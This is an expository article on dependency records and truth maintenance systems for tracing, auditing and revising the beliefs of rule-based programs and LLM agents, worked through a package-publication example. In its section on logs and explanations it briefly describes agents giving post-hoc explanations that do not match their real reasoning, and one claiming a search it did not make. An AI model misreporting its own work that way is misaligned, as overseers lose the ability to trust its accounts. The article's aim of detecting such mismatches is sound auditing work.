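# Recording what a reasoning system believes, why, and how its beliefs were revised, so that outsiders can trace them

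## What a dependency record is and what an observer can ask of it

A dependency record stores the statements a reasoning system accepts, the statements each one depends on, and the statements the system has retracted. The system may be a program that applies fixed rules, or an agent, meaning a program in which a language model calls tools and acts over many steps. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built such records since the 1970s, at first so that programs could retract wrong guesses. The records also interest people outside the system, such as auditors, customers or colleagues, who see its output and need to know what supports it to decide whether to rely on it.

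The unit of the record is the proposition, a statement that can be true or false, such as "the signing key is valid". A belief is a proposition that the system takes to be true. In a rule-based program, a belief is a mark on a database entry. What counts as a belief in a language model is disputed, and a later section discusses it. A commitment is a proposition that a system has publicly put forward or acted on, and to which others can hold it, whatever goes on inside the system. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether earlier parts of a conversation still support each new statement, and that keeps public commitments as a separate part of its records. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a team chooses a design for a shared editor. Alice commits to the design under three assumptions, and Bob puts his dissent on record. Others can hold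 Alice to her commitment without access to her private thoughts, and an outsider looking at an AI system is mostly in the same position.

Some propositions enter the record as premises, usually observations or assumptions, which the system accepts without deriving them from others in the record. Every other accepted proposition needs a justification, which is a set of propositions that together suffice, by a stated rule, for accepting it. Drawing the propositions as nodes, with an arrow from each supporting proposition to the one it supports, usually produces a directed acyclic graph, in which no path leads back to its start. Loops are banned because two claims could otherwise support each other without either resting on a premise. McAllester (1990) states in *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the early systems, that if Q appears among the reasons for P, then P must not appear among the reasons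 for Q.

Withdrawal means ceasing to accept a proposition, though the entry showing that the system once accepted it may remain. Revision is the larger operation of accepting new information and giving up enough old beliefs to stay consistent. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) shows why revision is hard with a small puzzle. Suppose someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They have to give up at least one belief, and logic alone does not settle which.

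### A package review with four premises

Suppose that a software team uses an agent to decide whether a package may go out to a public registry, from which other people will install it. The agent works from four premises:

- a: "the signing key is valid"
- b: "the package is signed with it"
- c: "the automatic scan found nothing"
- d: "the manual review found nothing"

From these it derives three further propositions:

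- S, "the signature is trustworthy", rests on a and b together.
- N, "no known vulnerability", rests on c alone or on d alone.
- P, "the package may be published", rests on S and N together.

The system accepts P exactly when a ∧ b ∧ (c ∨ d) holds among its premises, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

An observer's first question is why the system accepts P. To answer it, the observer traces P back through the record to its premises. P rests on S and N, S rests on a and b, and N rests on c or, separately, on d. Either {a, b, c} or {a, b, d} is therefore enough to support P, so someone who distrusts automatic scanners can see that the verdict does not depend on the scan. The record cannot show whether the key is valid, because a is a premise, and checking a premise means going outside the record.

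To answer the second question, which beliefs would lose their support if a given premise failed, an observer traces the record in the other direction. Suppose the owner revokes the key, so a no longer holds. S's only justification includes a, so S falls, and P falls with it. The premises b, c and d still hold, and so does N, so nobody has to repeat the scan or the review. Now suppose instead that a holds but c fails, because someone discovers that the scanner ran on last month's version of the package. d still supports N, so P holds. N and P fall only if d fails too.

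So it matters whether P needs c or only has it among its reasons. A person who follows every arrow forward from c will reach both N and P and may withdraw them unnecessarily. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper on removing discredited sources from knowledge graphs built by agents, notes that deleting everything downstream destroys items that a second, unaffected derivation still supports. Deleting too little is just as easy. In the paper's experiment, removing only the facts that came from a retracted source lowered the share of contaminated queries from 32.2% to 28.0%, because most of the contamination was in links and summaries derived from those facts.

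The observer may also ask when and why the system's position changed. The current graph does not show this. Suppose the agent accepted P on Monday, published the package on Tuesday, and received an advisory about the revoked key on Friday. Someone who opens the graph on Saturday will see that the system does not accept P, and might conclude that it published a package it had never cleared. To prevent this mistake, the record has to keep withdrawn entries, with the time and cause of each withdrawal. *PACMI* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of agents, separates retraction from deletion because an outdated entry is still the correct answer to a question about the past.

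He and colleagues give a conversational version of the same question, "why did we reject approach A?" In another of their scenarios, three engineers are tracing a chain of failures in a web service. At turn 7, someone points out that the error codes do not fit one hypothesis, and the team abandons it at turn 9. With a dependency record, an observer can look up the reason for the rejection instead of having to reread the transcript and work it out.

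### Logs, citations and explanations

Most organisations that run agents already keep some kind of record, which may be an activity log of what the agent did and when, a list of the documents behind each claim, or an explanation that the agent wrote for its readers afterwards. The table uses the package example to compare what an auditor would get from each kind of record in the week after the advisory.

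| Record | Why did the system clear the package? | What does the revoked key bring down? | When and why did the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The checks in order, with no sign of which ones the verdict needed | Nothing, until a reader reconstructs the links | Exact times; the tie between advisory and verdict is left to inference |
| Citation list | The key server's reply, the scan report, the review memo | Only claims that cite the key directly | Nothing |
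| Explanation written afterwards | A readable account, which may or may not be accurate | Only what its writer thought to mention | Whatever its writer included |
| Dependency record with its history | S and N, and beneath them the four premises | S and P, while N stands | Friday, because a fell |

The weakness of the log is that identical actions can have different reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) illustrates this with two runs of an agent that diagnoses database faults. In both runs the agent checks the same network component, with identical tool calls, and gets the same result. In one run it is working through every layer from the top, and in the other it has recognised a code in the error message. Vispute and Kadam do not rule out recovering the reason from the surrounding text, but they argue that the model may never have stated its reason,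 or may have made one up later, and that reasons extracted this way are too uneven to compare across thousands of runs.

Citations record only one step of support. A citation links a claim to a document, which is usually taken as given. It does not link the claim to the system's own earlier conclusions, and most of what can go wrong in the package review is in those links. P does not cite the key; it rests on S, which rests on a. An advisory about the key will match nothing in P's list of sources unless somebody copied S's sources into it.

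An explanation can cover all of this, and is often the most convenient of the four for a human reader. But it is written for an audience, and one of its known risks, according to Vispute and Kadam, is that the story is coherent but does not match the actual decision process. A dependency record that the agent fills in itself carries the same risk. Labelled fields make the reasons easier to search and test, but do not ensure that they are the real ones.

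This is one reason to keep the log as well. Vispute and Kadam capture tool calls outside the agent's control and compare them with the agent's own account. This comparison can catch an agent that says it searched one region when it sent the request to another. For the package, it would show whether the scan behind premise c ran.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes what happened, what influenced an outcome and what supports it. If the package's description advertises a security audit, and the agent skips a check after reading it, the claim has influenced the decision but doesn't support it. An agent that scans first and then reviews produces the same support graph as one that reviews first, so an auditor can't tell from the graph which step came first.

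*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm the missing links do in practice, using a case that closely resembles the package review. (The two groups overlap and share a first author.) In one simulated history, a library uses a model that carries a signature made with a key. In the first session, all three pass verification and the agent's memory stores the results. In session 23, the user mentions in passing an advisory that the key is no longer valid. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds a stored note that the library passed, which was true when written, and publishes the library without checking it again.

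Across all the histories, agents with a memory of separate facts published 62% of the objects whose failure lay upstream. The researchers then added a field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions it rested on, and had the memory suspend any verdict whose support had failed. The share dropped to 0.3%, and the agent ran 37% fewer checks than one that verifies everything. An agent that could see the whole store but had no recorded links still published 25%. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks.

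The conversations were simulated, and the agent never saw the links. The gain came from a mechanical search through the store. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system needs recorded dependencies to answer the second question correctly, but it doesn't show whether a person reading the same links would do as well.

### Origins

The first dependency records served the programs themselves. Problem solvers of the 1970s often had to guess, derive consequences from the guess, and back out when they met a contradiction. They commonly undid the most recent guess, even if it had played no part in the contradiction, and discarded everything derived since. In *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, Stallman and Sussman (1977) attached to each deduced fact the earlier facts and the rule that had produced it. Their program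 could then return to a guess that had contributed to the failure, and its user could inspect the reasons. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Jon Doyle's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this bookkeeping into a general method for finding the assumptions behind any belief and updating beliefs when an assumption is withdrawn. Twelve years later, McAllester thought the lasting idea was to give this task to an independent module, more than any particular algorithm. Doyle later used the term "reason maintenance", which is more accurate because such a module tracks what follows from what but cannot determine whether a premise is true. From the mid-1980s, logicians developed a theory of the related problem of which beliefs to give up.

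The idea has come back for language-model agents, whose memories accumulate conclusions that remain after the reasons for them no longer hold. *PACMI* presents itself as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) adapts Doyle's justifications to claims that circulate within an organisation, and *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) cites truth maintenance in support of keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim. Programs in the 1970s supplied each justification when they drew the inference, so the recorded links matched the inferences actually made. In a conversation with an agent, the link may be a sentence in a pasted build log that a language model has to detect. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on agent memory, the model recovered 99.8%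 of the true links when users stated them alongside the verdicts. When the links arrived in a different session from the verdicts, the share of unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%. If a link is missing, the old verdict stays in place, and a search through the recorded links will not find it.

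## What counts as support: joint reasons, alternative reasons, defeaters and cycles

S needs both of its reasons, a and b, while N needs only one of its reasons, c or d. A plain directed acyclic graph of the package review doesn't show this difference, because S and N each have two incoming arrows. The arrow from c to N shows that c bears on N, but not what happens to N if c is withdrawn, which is what an observer wants to find out.

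A program that works from the arrows alone must treat them all by one rule. If the rule is that a proposition stands as long as any of its reasons stands, N correctly survives the loss of the scan. But S also survives the revocation of the key, because b still points to it, and the agent goes on treating the package as fit to publish. If the rule is that a proposition falls as soon as any of its reasons falls, S correctly falls when the key is revoked, but N also falls when the scan is lost, although the manual review was enough to support it.

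*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that carry out research, gives a short proof that, under the any-reason rule, no choice of arrows can represent a claim that needs both E1 and E2. If E1 has an arrow to the claim, the claim survives on E1 alone, and the same goes for E2. If neither has an arrow, losing them has no effect on the claim.

### Justifications as sets

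The repair is to let a link start from a set of propositions:

- S has one justification, {a, b}.
- N has two, {c} and {d}.
- P has one, {S, N}.

A proposition holds when every member of at least one of its sets holds. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. An and-or graph represents the same information with ordinary arrows by making each justification a node. A justification node holds when all its members do, and a proposition holds when at least one of its justifications does. The package review needs four justification nodes. Replacing S and N in P's justification with their own sets gives {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} again. Some truth maintenance systems store such combinations of premises with every proposition, for use when a premise fails.

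Kumar and colleagues build their ledger of research claims on sets like these. For each claim, someone declares the sets of evidence that suffice for it, the premises that it requires whichever set supports it, and its "non-epistemic dependencies", meaning things whose loss should reopen the claim although they are not evidence for it. For N, a required premise might be that the checks covered the release now up for publication. A dependency might be the team's definition of "known vulnerability". If the team changes the definition, N needs another look, though the definition was never evidence about the package. A claim is live, in the ledger's vocabulary, exactly when

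(some sufficient set has only live members) ∧ (all required premises and dependencies are live).

A piece of evidence is live if nobody has rejected or replaced it, the run that produced it did not fail, and everything it derives from is live too.

To show what this adds, Kumar and colleagues put a claim through four revisions. The claim has two sufficient sets, {E1, E2} and {E3}, one required premise and one dependency.

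| What goes | With support sets | With separate arrows |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The claim stands on E3 | The claim stands |
| E1 and E3 | The claim falls | The claim stands on E2, which never sufficed |
| The required premise | The claim falls, though both sets are intact | The claim stands |
| The dependency | The claim falls, though no evidence has changed | The claim stands |

Separate arrows give the right answer only in the top row. Marking a premise as required has the same effect as copying it into every set, but stating it once makes it harder to leave out of a set by mistake.

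In a test on 815 synthetic revisions, the complete ledger found every claim that should have been withdrawn, and a version with separate arrows found 20.5% of them. That gap is weak evidence because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the test generator produced structures that separate arrows cannot express. On ten further revisions that the developers wrote, support sets identified the affected items exactly in all ten, separate arrows in six, and following every arrow forward in four.

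Their experiments with faulty records are more informative. When they entered every joint set as separate arrows, 57.1% of the manuscript statements that had lost their support stayed in place, although no link was missing. False links at a rate of 10% left 23.4% of unsupported statements in place, and at 30% they left 61.2%. In the package review, one false entry of {b} as a further justification for S would be enough to keep S in place after the key was revoked. The experimental records were also synthetic, so the percentages will not carry over to real projects, but the direction of the effect should.

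The ledger has two limits that matter for the package review. First, its claims can rest only on evidence, not on other claims, so P would have to list {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} directly, and an observer would no longer see S and N between the premises and the verdict. Second, somebody has to judge which sets of evidence suffice, including whether a repeated experiment is necessary for a claim or merely reinforces it. Kumar and colleagues have not yet measured how often independent annotators agree on such questions.

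### What a flat set leaves out

He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, use a simpler structure. They want several agents that manage the same cloud servers to agree on what they believe without having to produce identical text. Each agent keeps a "belief lineage", a directed acyclic graph in which a belief consists of its content, a justification set and a timestamp. The justification set is a flat collection of the log entries and earlier beliefs that led to the belief. N's set would be {c, d} and S's would be {a, b}, so the difference between them is lost again.

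When a premise turns out to be faulty, He and Yu mark all its descendants for removal and then try to re-derive those that still have a sound parent. If c fails, the system tries to rebuild N from d and should succeed. If a fails, it tries to rebuild S from b and should fail. The agent could have recorded when it first drew these inferences that d alone supports N but b alone does not support S. Without that record, each repair requires a new judgement, which takes time and may differ from the old one.

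P is also a problem, because it descends from c through N. The published rule lets a repair use only parents that are not descendants of c. This excludes N even if its own repair succeeds, so the system has to try to rebuild P from S alone. A careful model would not do so, and the agent would withdraw P even though a, b and d all hold. If the sufficient sets had been recorded, a program could have kept P without consulting a model.

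A flat set of causes also mixes reasons with mere influences, so it could include the advertised security audit alongside the scan report. Kumar and colleagues likewise point out that derivation records in general do not show whether an input was necessary, sufficient or incidental. Support sets show this only because someone has declared it.

### Reasons against

In the cases so far, a belief lost its support because one of its reasons was removed, but it can also lose support when a new reason is added. A defeater is a proposition that, once accepted, removes the support for another proposition. *Defeasible Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt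 that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case.

An advisory that lists a flaw in this release is a rebutting defeater for N. The discovery that the scanner ran on last month's version is an undercutting defeater, because it is a reason to stop relying on the scan but not a reason to think that the package has a vulnerability. Withdrawing c is a workable but slightly inaccurate way to record the discovery. The scan did find nothing, so c is still true, but it no longer supports N.

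Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a widely used way of working out what survives when reasons conflict. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. The arguments have no internal parts. Suppose there are three:

- A1: "The scan found nothing, so there is no known vulnerability."
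- A2: "An advisory lists a flaw in this package, so there is one."
- A3: "The advisory concerns an older release, so it has no bearing on this one."

A1 and A2 attack each other, because their conclusions conflict, and A3 attacks A2. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if the set attacks everything that attacks it. The cautious way to use this definition is to start from the empty set and keep adding whatever is acceptable. Nothing attacks A3, so it goes in first. A3 attacks the only attacker of A1, so A1 goes in next, and the process stops at {A1, A3}, which Dung calls the grounded extension. His own example, a quarrel over which of two warring governments is blocking negotiations, has the same structure. *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (Hunter, 2017) uses a medical example that also has this structure, in which two drugs for high blood pressure compete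 and the patient's emphysema rules one of them out.

Without A3, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. A bolder option is to use what Dung calls preferred extensions, the largest sets that contain no conflict and defend all their members. Here there are two, {A1} and {A2}. A cautious agent using the grounded extension would hold no view on whether the package has a known vulnerability, while a bold one using preferred extensions could accept N and publish. An outsider who has the complete graph still needs to know which definition the agent applied.

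Many records don't need attack links. If the team foresees an exception, it can add a premise that rules it out, so that N rests on {c, "the scan covered this release"} instead of {c}. If the key's owner revokes it, withdrawing a is enough, because nothing is in dispute. Attack links are needed when nobody foresaw an objection, or when an objection may itself fail. Suppose the agent responds to the advisory by deleting N's justifications, then learns that the advisory concerns an older release. Someone has to notice that N should be restored and enter its justifications again. In the argument graph, A1 is reinstated as soon as A3 is added. Attack links also let an observer distinguish a proposition with no support from one that has both support and an unanswered objection. Kumar and colleagues keep this distinction by labelling a claim "contested" when it has live evidence on both sides,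 though their ledger does not weigh the two sides against each other.

Attack links cannot replace support links, though. Since Dung's arguments have no parts, nobody can trace A1 back to its premises or see what else depends on the scan. Pollock put both kinds of link in one graph. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System*, a node is undefeated exactly when the nodes that directly support it are all undefeated and every node that attacks it is defeated.

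Brewka and Woltran (2010), in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, go further and attach to every node an acceptance condition, a formula that gives its status for every combination of its parents. Let u be "the scan ran on last month's version" and v be "an advisory lists a flaw in this release". The condition for N is then

((c ∧ ¬u) ∨ d) ∧ ¬v.

If the agent accepts u, the scan no longer supports N, but the manual review keeps it in. If the agent accepts v, N is out whatever the two checks found. A drawing with a minus sign on both arrows would not show this difference. For n incoming links there are 2^(2^n) possible conditions, or 16 for two parents and 65,536 for the four that N now has, and the arrows alone do not determine which one applies. Some links do not have a fixed sign. If a node's condition is that exactly one of two parents is in, each parent supports the node while the other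 is out and counts against it while the other is in.

### Circular support

Two propositions can each follow from the other when a third connects them. Suppose the team stores a release in two places and compares the files:

- x: "the file on the build server is release 2.4"
- y: "the file on the download mirror is release 2.4"
- m: "the two files are identical"

The agent can infer y from x and m, and x from y and m. Both inferences are sound, and both are worth storing because the agent may learn either x or y first. If it learns x from the build log, x has two justifications, {build log} and {y, m}, and y has one, {x, m}.

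Now the build log turns out to belong to another project. Neither x nor y is any longer connected to an observation of what the file contains. But each still seems to have support, x from {y, m} and y from {x, m}, so a system that tests each belief only against its immediate reasons would keep both for ever.

The remedy is to require well-founded support, which means that the system can rebuild its accepted propositions by starting with the premises alone and adding each proposition only when a complete justification for it is already in place. With the build log gone, the system starts from m, finds no complete justification for x or y, and accepts neither. A system can store both inferences without breaking McAllester's ban on circular reasons, as long as the support it currently uses contains no loop.

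Accepting as little as possible does not always rule out propositions that only support each other. It works if x and y support each other and no other proposition is involved, because the agent can consistently accept both or neither, and the smaller position is right. Brewka and Woltran add a third proposition that counts as accepted unless y is. Here it could be z, "the mirror is serving an outdated release", which the team assumes until it has evidence to the contrary. The agent can now consistently accept x and y, or z alone. Neither position contains the other, so both are minimal, and the unfounded pair survives. Brewka and Woltran therefore borrow a construction from logic programming that rebuilds the accepted set step by step and rejects self-supporting loops. Graphs that contain only attacks do not have this problem, because a loop between A1 and A2 leaves a dispute open but cannot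 support either argument.

Timestamps remove loops in another way. Schwartz (2014), in *Dynamic Reasoning Systems*, treats reasoning as a sequence of numbered entries. Each entry carries its time, a list of the earlier entries it came from, a list of the later entries that used it, and a mark for believed or disbelieved. Since an entry can cite only earlier ones, no path can return to its start. The same proposition may appear several times:

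1. The build log (external source)
2. m (external source)
3. x, from 1
4. y, from 2 and 3
5. x, from 2 and 4

The chain of entries no longer loops back to its start. If the agent withdraws entry 1 and follows the lists forward, it also correctly withdraws entries 3, 4 and 5.

The drawback is that support now belongs to entries instead of propositions. Suppose a maintainer confirms x before the mistake about the build log is discovered, and the agent records this as entry 6. After the discovery, entry 6 is still believed, but entry 4 is not, because it was derived from entry 3. The agent therefore stops accepting y, even though it still accepts x and m, and has to derive y again. An observer who asks whether the system accepts x will find two disbelieved entries and one believed entry. The direction of the links also depends on what the agent happened to learn first. If it had started from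 the mirror, the same facts would have produced a record in which x rests on y.

Versioned records have a similar drawback. In Kumar and colleagues' ledger, evidence that replaces an older item does not inherit that item's links. If the team repeats the scan on the current release, the new report supports nothing until someone links it to N. This is the safe choice, since the new scan might have found something, but it adds work at every correction.

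### What kind of support a link records

A justification is enough for accepting a proposition, but it need not guarantee that the proposition is true. If the team's policy is that any package with a trustworthy signature and no known vulnerability may go out, then P follows deductively from S, N and the policy, so it must be true if they all are. The step from c to N is not deductive, because a scanner can miss a flaw that is already public. Pollock, in an essay also called *Defeasible Reasoning*, points out that many familiar inferences are of this second kind. Someone who believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey has a good reason but may still be wrong.

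A probabilistic link quantifies the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scan misses one vulnerable package in ten and the manual review misses one in five. If the misses are independent, one vulnerable package in fifty gets past both checks. If the agent then has to discount the scan, that rises to one in five. N still has the support set {d}, even though the risk of missing a vulnerable package has risen tenfold. If the scanner and the reviewer rely on the same list of flaws, their misses will tend to coincide, and up to one vulnerable package in ten may get past both. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger cannot represent such dependence between justifications that look separate. Dependence also affects joint reasons. If S and N are each 90% likely, the probability that both hold can range from 80% to 90%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

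Some graphs record only that one proposition makes another more or less credible. Nikooroo and Engel (2025), in *Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones*, give each link a sign and a weight, and state that the weights are neither logical entailments nor probabilities. They start from a prior for each proposition, such as the trustworthiness of its source, and repeatedly compute

new confidence = (1 − α) × prior + α × (support − η × contradiction),

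keeping the result between 0 and 1. α sets how much the neighbours count, and η how heavily contradiction weighs. If the combined influence of the links is small enough, the values settle on a single solution, wherever the calculation starts.

Such a graph may contain loops, but Nikooroo and Engel's formula then counts the same evidence more than once. The files on the server and the mirror illustrate this. With m left out, α set to 0.5 and every link at full weight, x has a prior of 0.8 and y a prior of 0. If x supports y but y does not support x, x settles at 0.4 and y at 0.2. If they support each other, x settles at about 0.53 and y at about 0.27. Confidence in x rises by a third, although all the support for y comes from x. If the prior of x drops to 0, both values fall to 0, so x and y cannot sustain each other without that prior.

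Suppose the package had a known vulnerability on the day the agent accepted N. If the links from c and d to N are deductive, both c and d must have been false, and an auditor should look for a faulty scan report and a faulty review memo. If the links are probabilistic or evidential, both documents may be accurate, and the auditor has to ask whether two clean results were enough to justify publishing.

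## Updating the graph when a premise is withdrawn

Once a record stores support sets, a program can work out which propositions lose their support when a premise fails. Researchers have developed two main methods. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) keeps one current set of accepted propositions and corrects it after each change. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that stores with each proposition every minimal combination of premises that supports it, so a program can look up the effect of a withdrawal. Developers of agent memories have recently reused such methods, as a later section describes.

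Both systems divide the work between two programs. A problem solver draws inferences and reports each one to a maintenance system, which stores it and works out what to accept. In the package review, the agent is the problem solver. The agent works with the content of the propositions, while the maintenance system handles them only as symbols, with recorded relations such as S having the justification {a, b}. So the agent also has to report when two propositions conflict.

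### Doyle's system

Doyle's system labels a node IN if it currently accepts the proposition and OUT if it does not. OUT doesn't mean false. "The key is valid" and "The key is not valid" would be separate nodes with their own labels, and both could be OUT if the system had no reason to accept either.

A justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on its in-list is IN and every node on its out-list is OUT. A node is IN when it has at least one valid justification and its support is well-founded. All four justifications in the package review have empty out-lists, so for now they work exactly like support sets.

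When a node has several valid justifications, the system picks one as its current support. Suppose that it has picked {c} for N, and that the team withdraws c after learning that the scanner ran on last month's version. In outline, the update runs as follows:

1. The system sets c to OUT and collects the nodes whose current support includes c, then the nodes whose current support includes any of those. This yields N and P.
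2. It treats the labels of N and P as undecided.
3. It looks for an undecided node with a justification that is valid without help from other undecided nodes. N has one, {d}, so N returns to IN with {d} as its current support. P can now rely on S and N, so it returns to IN as well.
4. It sets any node that is still undecided to OUT. Here there are none.

If the system had already picked {d} for N, step 1 would have found nothing to reconsider.

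Now the owner revokes the key, and the team withdraws a. Step 1 collects S and P. The only justification for S includes a, so S stays undecided in step 3, and so does P, which depends on S. Step 4 sets both to OUT. N keeps its label because its support has not changed. The justifications of S and P stay in the store, so if the revocation turns out to be a mistake, both return to IN without the agent repeating any inference.

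Step 2 prevents circular support. In the example of the two copies of release 2.4, withdrawing the build log makes x and y undecided together, so neither can restore the other and both end up OUT.

When all out-lists are empty, a well-designed update takes time proportional to the number of links in the affected part of the graph. As Doyle later pointed out, nodes can represent things other than beliefs, such as rules or procedures. The team could therefore enter its publication policy as a node and let the system find the verdicts to reopen when the policy changes.

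### Defaults and loops

An out-list lets a proposition depend on the absence of another. Let r be "a revocation notice for the key is known". The team can justify a with an empty in-list and an out-list containing r, instead of entering a as a premise. The key then counts as valid unless a revocation notice is known.

At first r has no justification, so r is OUT and a is IN. On Friday the advisory arrives and the agent enters r. This invalidates the justification for a, so a goes OUT, and S and P follow. If the advisory turns out to concern another key, the team withdraws r, and a, S and P all return to IN. When the team entered a as a premise, someone had to decide to withdraw it and later to restore it, but now the record contains the reason for both changes.

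The out-list tests what the record contains, not whether the key is sound. r is OUT whether the agent checked the revocation list this morning and found nothing or nobody has ever checked. To make the difference visible, the team can add "the agent checked the revocation list today" to the in-list of a.

Loops through out-lists cause more trouble. Suppose the team has two rules for releases:

- A release is cleared unless it is on hold.
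- A cleared release goes on hold for a final check.

If "cleared" is IN, "on hold" is IN, so "cleared" must be OUT. But if "cleared" is OUT, "on hold" loses its only justification and goes OUT, so "cleared" must be IN. No labelling satisfies both rules, and a program that keeps correcting the wrong label will run forever. De Kleer notes that loops with an odd number of out-list links can have this effect, and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

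An even number of such links can produce several labellings. Suppose the copies on the build server and the mirror differ, and the team treats each as official unless the other is. Either copy can be official, but not both. The program picks one, possibly because of the order in which the agent entered the rules, and an observer cannot tell from the labels that the other was equally acceptable. A second run on the same information could pick the other copy.

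Deciding whether a graph with out-lists has an acceptable labelling is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed labelling, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. A team can avoid this problem by banning loops that pass through an out-list. The program can then label the graph in layers, settling r before a, and there is always exactly one acceptable labelling.

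### Backtracking from a contradiction

The agent can also mark a node as contradictory, meaning that it must not stay IN. Suppose b is now a default too, and the package counts as signed with the key unless t, "the build log names a different key", is IN. The registry then rejects the signature, and the agent records this as v. Since v and S cannot both be right, the agent adds a contradictory node with the justification {S, v}, and that node comes IN.

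Like Stallman and Sussman's program, Doyle's system now uses dependency-directed backtracking to look for a guess that contributed to the contradiction. It follows the current supports back from the contradictory node, through S, to a and b, without examining c or d. It stops at a and b because both rest on an out-list, which is how Doyle defines an assumption.

The system now has to give up a or b. The next section covers how it should choose. Suppose it picks a. Since a is IN because r is OUT, the system has to bring r IN to retract a. It does this by giving r a justification that contains b, the remaining assumption. The justification should also contain v, so that it lapses if the registry's rejection was an error. When r comes IN, a goes OUT, then S and P do too, and the contradiction disappears. If the build log is later found to name a different key, b goes OUT, r loses its new justification,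 and a comes back IN.

This can mislead an outside reader. Node r, "a revocation notice for the key is known", is now IN, although nobody has received a notice. Someone who looks only at the label will search for a document that doesn't exist, and only the justification {b, v} shows why r is IN. "There is reason to think the key is no longer valid" would be a safer wording for a node on an out-list.

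The system also stores the combination of assumptions behind each contradiction, called a nogood, so that it never tries that combination again. De Kleer illustrates the work saved with an artificial puzzle that has three choices, each with two options and a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Backtracking by undoing the latest guess takes 14, but eight of those repeat calculations whose results the program threw away. A program that keeps its justifications needs only the other six.

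### De Kleer's system

De Kleer developed his system because he was writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, predicts what the circuit should do, and compares the prediction with measurements. If they differ, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false. To decide what to measure next, the program must compare several incompatible explanations, but Doyle's system can work with only one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

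Switching between positions can also leave inferences unmade. Suppose the revocation notice arrives when the agent has derived S but not yet P, and the agent stops work on the release. Two days later the notice turns out to concern another key, so a and S return to IN, but P is still missing because the agent never derived it. The agent must either start again from the beginning or search for the inferences it missed. De Kleer reviews four remedies and finds none completely satisfactory. An observer who finds no P in such a record can't tell whether P lacks support or the agent just hadn't derived it.

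His solution is to label each proposition with the premises it ultimately depends on. He calls the premises that may be withdrawn assumptions, and a set of them an environment. A proposition's label is a list of environments that meets four conditions:

- The proposition follows from every environment in the label.
- Every consistent environment that yields the proposition is in the label or contains one that is.
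- No environment in the label contains another.
- No environment in the label is contradictory.

To compute a proposition's label, the system takes each of its justifications and merges one environment from each member, in every possible combination. It pools the results from all the justifications and deletes the environments that break the third or fourth condition. If the label has changed, the system recomputes the labels of the propositions that this one helps justify.

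In the package review, each premise starts with itself as its only environment. S needs both a and b, so its label contains one environment, {a, b}. N has two justifications with one member each, so its label contains two environments, {c} and {d}. P's label combines the environment of S with each environment of N, which gives {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}.

Nothing had to be deleted there. In de Kleer's own example, an inference uses one proposition with the label {A, B}, {B, C, D} and another with the label {A, C}, {D, E}, and the system has already recorded {A, B, E} as contradictory. Merging gives four environments:

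- {A, B, C} stays.
- {A, B, C, D} goes, because it contains {A, B, C}.
- {A, B, D, E} goes, because it contains the contradictory set {A, B, E}.
- {B, C, D, E} stays.

Once the labels are in place, withdrawing a premise requires no relabelling. To decide whether a statement still holds, the program checks whether the remaining premises include all of at least one of its environments. If c is withdrawn, a, b and d remain. They include the environment {a, b, d}, so P holds. If a is withdrawn instead, b, c and d remain. They include no environment for S or P, so neither holds, but they include {c} and {d}, so N holds. De Kleer stores each environment as a string of bits, so each check takes very few machine operations.

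Circular justifications are harmless. In the example of the two copies, x has the label {build log} and y has {build log, m}. When the system follows the inference from y back to x, it gets {build log, m} again. Because that set contains {build log}, which x already has, the system deletes it and stops. If the team withdraws the build log, neither label has an environment left. Unlike Schwartz's numbered entries, the labels do not depend on the order in which the agent learns things, so two auditors who enter the same inferences in different orders get the same labels.

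### Contradictory sets

Suppose someone reads the scanner's configuration and finds that it never runs on packages with a valid signature. If a and b hold, the scan cannot have taken place, so c must be false. The agent reports this conflict, and the system records {a, b, c} as a nogood and deletes it from P's label, which leaves {a, b, d}. S's label still contains {a, b}, and N's still contains {c} and {d}, because those sets are consistent on their own.

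The four premises are no longer consistent together. The largest consistent selections are {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, and only the first supports P. De Kleer's system keeps all three selections available and leaves the choice to the problem solver. If a, b and c were defaults in Doyle's system, it would have to give up one of them immediately. Giving up c would keep P supported through d, while giving up a or b would leave P without support. An observer reading the labels would see only one of these outcomes and might not realise that it depended on a choice.

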